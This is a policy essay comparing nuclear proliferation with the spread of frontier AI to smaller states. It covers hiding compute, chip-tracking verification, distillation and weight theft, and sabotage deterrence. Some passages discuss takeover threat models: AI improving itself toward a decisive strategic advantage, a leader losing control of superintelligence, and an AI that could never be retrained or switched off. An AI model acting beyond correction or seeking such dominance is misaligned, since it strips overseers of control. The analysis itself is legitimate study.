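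The Axios report also shows the value of human sources. Outsiders are most likely to learn how far an AI project has got from people inside it, as they did from a senior official in Taiwan's nuclear programme. But employees of an American company can talk to reporters at much less risk than employees of a secret state project. Sources can also be out of date, as the CIA's source on South Africa seems to have been in 1983.

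### Bigger clusters and cheaper training

Frontier AI is harder to hide than South Africa's bomb because of its scale. South Africa's enrichment plant, the Y-Plant, was small and could close once it had made enough enriched uranium. A frontier developer needs a data centre that uses as much electricity as a large power station produces, and it has to keep buying chips. Each purchase goes through a supply chain with very few companies at the top, so suppliers would see more signs of the project than South Africa's suppliers did.

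The argument on the other side is that the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling. Better training methods need fewer operations, and better chips fit more of them into a smaller building. Suppose that the requirement fell by a factor of three each year. An ability that took 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would be difficult to conceal, would be within reach of 10,000 after:

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 3} \approx 2.1\ \text{years}$$

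*Introducing Plan A* warns that once somebody can train a dangerous model on the kind of hardware universities own, any country could be hiding a few suitable computers. Developers could also split a training run among many small sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that this would bring its own risk of exposure, because a large network would need tens of thousands of installations and technicians to visit each one. The argument assumes an agreement that protects whistleblowers and tracks nearly all chips, so it is less reassuring without one.

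Both arguments are right, but they concern different goals. Cheaper training could let a smaller state secretly build a dangerous model, such as one good at cyberattacks. It would not make that state a serious competitor, because developers with more chips can use the same improvements and stay ahead. A smaller state could compete if its researchers found a much better method and kept it secret. Nobody can rule that out, and counting chips would not reveal it, but the researchers would have to find the method with far fewer chips for experiments than their rivals have.

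### Checking with the state's permission

Proposals to verify AI agreements are meant to make data centres easier to inspect. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts the methods by whose help they need. Outsiders can use some, such as satellites, without the suspected state's consent. Others, such as inspections, need that state's permission, and features built into chips need the manufacturers' cooperation.

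Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose tracking chips from the factory onwards, because they doubt that outsiders can reliably find every worrying data centre. Tracking works for sites of any size, since even a small hidden one needs chips that have gone missing from the records. It works best for new chips, because those sold before tracking begins are harder to account for, as South Africa's past enrichment was for inspectors.

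Other proposals borrow from nuclear safeguards. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests monitoring purchases of data-centre equipment and checking that buildings match their declared designs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar checks for hidden rooms, like the lower level at Yongbyon that North Korea did not show inspectors.

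Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were computing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, using passive splitters on its optical cables. Inspectors could later check the recordings against the work the operator had declared. This is meant to stop the results of an undeclared training run from leaving through those cables unnoticed. A demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

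Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their scheme would require special hardware in the data centres, and another data centre, trusted by both sides, to analyse the results without exposing commercial or military secrets. It would address the main weakness of satellite images, which can't show what the chips are doing, but only at sites where a state lets inspectors install the hardware.

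South Africa could refuse nuclear inspections and keep using its own uranium, but a smaller state building advanced AI would need foreign chips, and the United States could make data-centre inspections a condition of selling them.

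## Would copying, theft or a late start be enough?

North Korea tested its first bomb 61 years after the United States did, but the delay did little to reduce the bomb's value. Once a state can destroy a few of an enemy's cities, that enemy has a strong reason not to attack, however many weapons it owns. If a surprise attack destroyed 95 per cent of North Korea's 60 or so warheads, about three would be left, and the attacker could not be sure of stopping them all. A rival's weapons make an arsenal less valuable only if they can destroy it on the ground or shoot it down in flight.

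A bomb that works well enough is useful even if rivals have better ones, but an AI model's usefulness seems to depend largely on how it compares with other models. This is the most serious objection to drawing lessons about AI from nuclear weapons. If a smaller state finishes a model in 2027 that matches the best of 2026, its rivals will be using something better. How much that matters depends on what the state wants the model for.

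### What an older model is good for

An AI model developed late would make a poor deterrent. It cannot destroy anything by itself, so any threat based on it would depend on cyberattacks, drones or some other weapon. A government can prove that it has a bomb by exploding one, but if it demonstrates a cyberweapon, the target can fix the flaw it exploits. Nuclear warheads probably protect Britain, France and North Korea better than any late model would, even against a country with far more advanced AI.

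Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, would struggle to overcome nuclear weapons. Governments can keep launch systems off computer networks, and an attempt to disable every launcher at once would probably leave some working, perhaps dozens. Hendrycks and colleagues are less confident that nuclear deterrents would hold. They describe a "subnuclear dominance", in which AI-built weapons let one state subdue others without touching their nuclear deterrents, and a "strategic monopoly", in which the weapons defeat the deterrents too. Their examples include sensors that reveal submarines and defences that stop an enemy's missiles. If these worked, older nuclear weapons would lose value, as older AI models do.

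An older model can still do real damage in a cyberattack, because success depends on the target's defences. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a test of GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. The test used security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3 turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender with a better model might find and fix flaws sooner, but many organisations are slow to install fixes, and an attacker needs to find only one of them.

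In the economy, a state can use AI or sell it, and a late model is much better for using than for selling. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from data on how long a task, measured by the time it would take a person, a model can complete. Open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, which companies run on their own servers and do not publish. For closed models the length of task doubles every 5.5 months, so the best of them can manage tasks longer by a factor of:

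$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

That matters for long projects, but Mozilla adds that either kind of model is good enough for tasks under eight hours. A company that automates its accounts saves the same work whether or not a better model exists abroad.

Selling models is harder. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, says that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". A smaller state's developer would have to compete with both better closed models and free open ones.

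Military advantage depends on the opponent. A year-old model might give a state a large edge over a neighbour that had barely adopted AI, and almost none over the United States. Most smaller states worry more about their neighbours, so a late model could be worth having even if it left the balance between the superpowers unchanged. The side with better technology also does not always win, as the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021 showed.

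### How far behind are the followers?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared six technologies that the superpowers raced to build, including the atomic bomb, satellites and intercontinental missiles. The runner-up was between one month and five years behind. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading guide to the book, summarises this range as "a few months to a few years". Spying, published research and simply knowing that the technology could be built often helped the runner-up.

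Smaller states took decades to get the atomic bomb. The table uses Bostrom's dates, except for Israel, which he puts at 1979 with a question mark. Most specialists think Israel had weapons by about 1967. The last two rows come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measures the time between a closed model on public sale first reaching a score and the public release of the weights of an open model that matched it.

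| Event | Time after the first to do it |
|---|---|
| Soviet atomic test | 4 years |
| British test | 7 years |
| French test | 15 years |
| Chinese test | 19 years |
| Israel's first weapons | About 22 years |
| Indian test | 29 years |
| South Africa's first usable device | 34 years |
| Pakistani test | 53 years |
| North Korean test | 61 years |
| Release of Amazon Ergo's weights, December 2026 | 175 days |
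| Release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, November 2026 | 64 days |

The American atomic monopoly lasted 1,505 days, from 16 July 1945 to 29 August 1949, by the dates in Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. It took less than a twentieth of that time for a model as good as Claude Fable 5.1 to become free to download.

The nuclear dates, however, show when a state could make a bomb for itself, while the AI dates show when a Chinese company, Moonshot, and an American one, Amazon, gave models away. The AI dates don't show how long a smaller state would need to build such a model itself. A state that relies on downloads also falls a day further behind every day until somebody publishes a better model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93.

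By other measures, the followers are further behind. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, which is about the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Developers may be tuning their models to the public questions, in which case the shortest lags understate the real gap. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

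Even so, the lag has shrunk. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* reports that OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023 and no open model matched it until July 2024, 16 months later. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and an open model matched it seven months later, in December. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October 2026, only one closed model scored higher on a widely used index, and that closed model cost twice as much to use.

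### Download, copy, steal or rent

Downloading is the easiest shortcut. Kimi K3, Moonshot's model of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, as Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reports. If each takes one byte, then holding the model in the memory of Nvidia H100s requires:

$$\frac{2{,}800\ \text{GB}}{80\ \text{GB per chip}} = 35\ \text{chips}$$

Running a downloaded model takes some extra memory, but a few dozen chips are enough. They cost only about a million dollars and would be too few to spot by satellite. Serving a whole economy or army would take many thousands. A state also cannot learn from the download how to make the next model. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. Some smaller projects are exceptions. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model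 on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and training code.

The supply of downloadable models depends on decisions made in other countries. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would not have stopped the Chinese company Moonshot from releasing its models, but China's government could impose its own restrictions. A company that catches up with the leaders may also prefer to charge for its best model.

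A developer can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), an advisory from the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, six Chinese companies have done this since at least late 2024, in millions of exchanges. The agencies think it made development faster and cheaper, and call it the core of the companies' strategy. They allege that one of the six, Moonshot, trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

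Some of the advisory's details cannot be right. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 only in August 2025, and R1 had come out that January. Moonshot credits K3's improvement to its own design work. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) adds that the company improved its model again with K3.1 Pro after American companies had strengthened their defences against copying. This does not refute the charge, because Moonshot could still have been using answers it collected earlier. Moonshot's engineers probably did original work and used copied answers to speed it up.

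A smaller state could gain from distillation too, but it would need enough chips to train on the stronger model's answers and continued access to that model, which the owner can cut off. Distillation is also more useful for following a leader than for overtaking one.

Stealing weights could bring a state closer to the frontier than either method, because the thief might get a private model better than anything on sale. Bostrom thought that a rival who could watch the leader closely might still need many months to switch to a better approach. A reader commenting on KatjaGrace's guide objected that a rival with the leader's code could just run it, which is true of a finished model. But building the next one takes the training methods, the data and people who understand them, so the state would have to steal again or its stolen model would go out of date. Any smaller state would also be worse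 off than China, which Delaney notes might not be competitive even with the same models as the United States, because it has less compute to run them on.

Renting compute suits a country with good researchers and friendly relations with Washington, but the cloud company can end the contract at any time, and the American government can order it to.

| Shortcut | What the state gets | What it still depends on |
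|---|---|---|
| Downloading open weights | A model usually two to six months behind the best on sale | Foreign companies that keep publishing; chips to run the model |
| Training on a stronger model's answers | Faster and cheaper development | Access to the stronger model; chips for training |
| Stealing weights | Possibly a model better than any on sale | Chips to run it; another theft to stay close |
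| Renting compute | A large cluster without building one | The cloud company and its government |
| Pakistan's stolen centrifuge designs | A way to make bomb material for decades | Foreign parts, until its engineers could make their own |

Pakistan couldn't use its centrifuge designs at first, because its engineers needed years to learn to make the machines. Stolen model weights would work within days on chips the thief already had. But the designs kept their value much longer than stolen weights would. North Korea's older enrichment halls probably still use a centrifuge descended from the same European work, half a century after Khan copied it. A model stolen six months ago would be about as old as the best American open-weight model.

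### Could an early lead shut everyone else out?

Some people think a lead of even a few months could become permanent. Bostrom called the result a "decisive strategic advantage", one large enough to let a single project dominate the world completely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writing of "robust military superiority".

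The argument depends on AI improving AI. At first, human researchers do most of the work, and projects that started at different times advance at similar rates. An AI system then reaches what Bostrom called the crossover point, where it begins to contribute more to its own improvement than people do. Progress speeds up, and the gap between the leader and the others widens.

Bostrom gave an example in which a project takes nine months to go from human-level AI to the crossover point and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A rival that starts L months later reaches its own crossover point in month 9 + L. The leader finishes before that if:

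$$9 + L > 12 \quad\Rightarrow\quad L > 3\ \text{months}$$

Bostrom's example used a lead of six months. The best open-weight model was 93 days behind in early December 2026, which is almost exactly at the limit. This match is weak evidence, because he chose the numbers only to illustrate the point. If every stage took ten times as long, a rival three months behind would be close enough to keep up. But the example shows why a lag that looks trivial compared with the nuclear ones could still matter more.

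Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in a guest passage in KatjaGrace's guide that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a lead still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined unless the lead makes it enormously more productive. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity. This reply has weakened since 2014 because the teams have grown. In late 2026 Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year on compute, so by the same arithmetic it would need a 250-fold jump, which is still a lot to expect before others catch up.

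Nuclear history also gives some support to the sceptics. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and did not use it to stop the Soviet bomb. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* makes a similar point about civilian inventions: Edison's early lead in electricity made him rich but did not make America dominant. However, the article explicitly assumes that AI is a normal technology. People who expect a decisive lead reject that assumption because they expect AI to design its successors, which atomic bombs and light bulbs did not do.

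If the argument for a decisive lead is right, every follower loses, including China, and a smaller state would have no chance. Open-weight models are lagging less than they did, which is evidence against the argument so far. That evidence is weak because the measured lag leaves out models that companies keep to themselves.

### Would falling costs spread dangerous abilities?

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, likens AI to nuclear technology in its possible consequences but thinks AI spreads far more easily. Fission needs rare materials and complex plants, while a model can spread cheaply once someone releases the weights. Cryptography may be a closer precedent. Governments kept most of it to themselves while it needed expensive machines, then lost control in the 1980s and 1990s as researchers published their methods and ordinary computers became fast enough to run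 them.

On this view, smaller states will get dangerous abilities without catching up with anyone. The Firefox test supports this for cyberattacks. Hendrycks and colleagues think the danger is serious enough that governments and companies should keep advanced chips and the weights of the best models from "rogue actors", which they use to cover both terrorists and "small pariah states". North Korea would be a target of such controls rather than a partner in them.

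The best reply is that falling costs also help defenders. Whoever has the better model gets each new ability a few months before it becomes freely available, and can use that time to find and fix weaknesses. The cryptographers' victory did little harm, because their technology mostly protected people. But a few months help only if defenders act quickly, and some dangers, such as an engineered disease, can't be fixed as simply as a software flaw.

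### Bargaining instead of building

Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published a strategy for "middle powers" such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The strategy advises them against building frontier AI, because catching up with the United States would be very hard. It advises them instead to bargain for access to American models on the same terms as American companies, using as leverage what they have that the United States needs to stay ahead of China.

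Some of the suggestions are ordinary business. Middle powers could host secure data centres in return for guaranteed access, buy large stakes in AI companies, or use so many American models that cutting them off would be expensive. They also need a fallback if Washington refuses, and the only realistic one the author sees is threatening to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Later, they might even demand the means to disable American data centres if the United States broke its promises.

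If the first stage does not preserve enough influence for the middle powers, the plan's second stage is for them to insist that superintelligence be built to refuse to help anyone crush them. The author admits that a truly binding version would require the United States to give up power permanently to an AI it could never retrain or switch off, which might seem insane to Americans and would be very hard to verify. The second stage is a weak fallback because the middle powers would be making their largest demand after their bargaining power had shrunk.

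The first stage is more practical, but the nuclear cases reveal a weakness in it. Taiwan and South Korea gave up their weapons programmes because they relied on American protection, and they still rely on it. A threat to supply China would put that protection at risk, so Washington might not believe the threat. One reader of the article asked whether the middle powers would act as a bloc or make separate deals. The United States would have good reason to offer them separate deals.

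A less hostile version would write the exchange into an agreement. Hatz describes a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe called "Chips for Peace", modelled on the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. This resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and critics complain that both divide the world into countries that have the technology and countries that do not. The deal would appeal to a smaller state only if the shared benefits were worth more than what it could get by downloading.

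### Threats of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals will not let any state race to superintelligence, because the leader might lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks that spoil training runs and going as far as strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let others see what happens inside.

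Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, using China and the United States as the example, and estimates how likely each is:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
- If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
- If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

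Treating the three as largely independent gives the chance that sabotage restrains the leader:

$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 0.25$$

These are one researcher's judgements, but they show how quickly a plausible argument becomes doubtful when it depends on several things being true. A particular difficulty with the second claim is that AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable, so there may never be an obvious moment to strike. Delaney answers that vague warnings can also deter. For example, Russia cannot know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, and that probably makes it more careful.

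Smaller states could try to compete by sabotaging the leaders' projects. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American projects, because it cannot compete in AI any other way. A six-month delay would be longer than the best open-weight models' current lag, so even a state that relied entirely on downloaded models would benefit. But few smaller states could strike data centres in the United States and survive the response. Most would be limited to cyberattacks, which a better-equipped defender might stop.

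Smaller states are more likely to be the victims of sabotage. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, but nobody bombed the nuclear plants of a state that could already retaliate with nuclear weapons. Like Syria, a smaller state whose whole AI effort depended on one large data centre could lose it all in an attack on a single building. If sabotage becomes normal, it will restrain weak latecomers before it restrains the leaders.

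### Is the comparison worth making?

Hatz collects the arguments of critics who think nuclear weapons and AI differ too much for one to teach us about the other. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware that governments developed, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology whose development is led by private companies. Software is also hard to detect, experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably.

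Hatz replies that the differences can make a comparison useful, because we learn something by finding out that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Nuclear history also provides precise terms for strategic problems and shows that governments once seriously considered proposals that now sound extreme, such as putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international body.

This is a good defence of studying the nuclear cases, but it does not support every conclusion people draw from them. The argument that a poor country could build frontier AI because North Korea built a bomb works only if the two technologies are alike in the ways that made North Korea's success possible and worthwhile. North Korea could take decades over a design that did not go out of date, and nobody could buy, download or steal a finished bomb in the meantime. A state can get a good AI model almost at once,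 but staying close to the best models is much harder.
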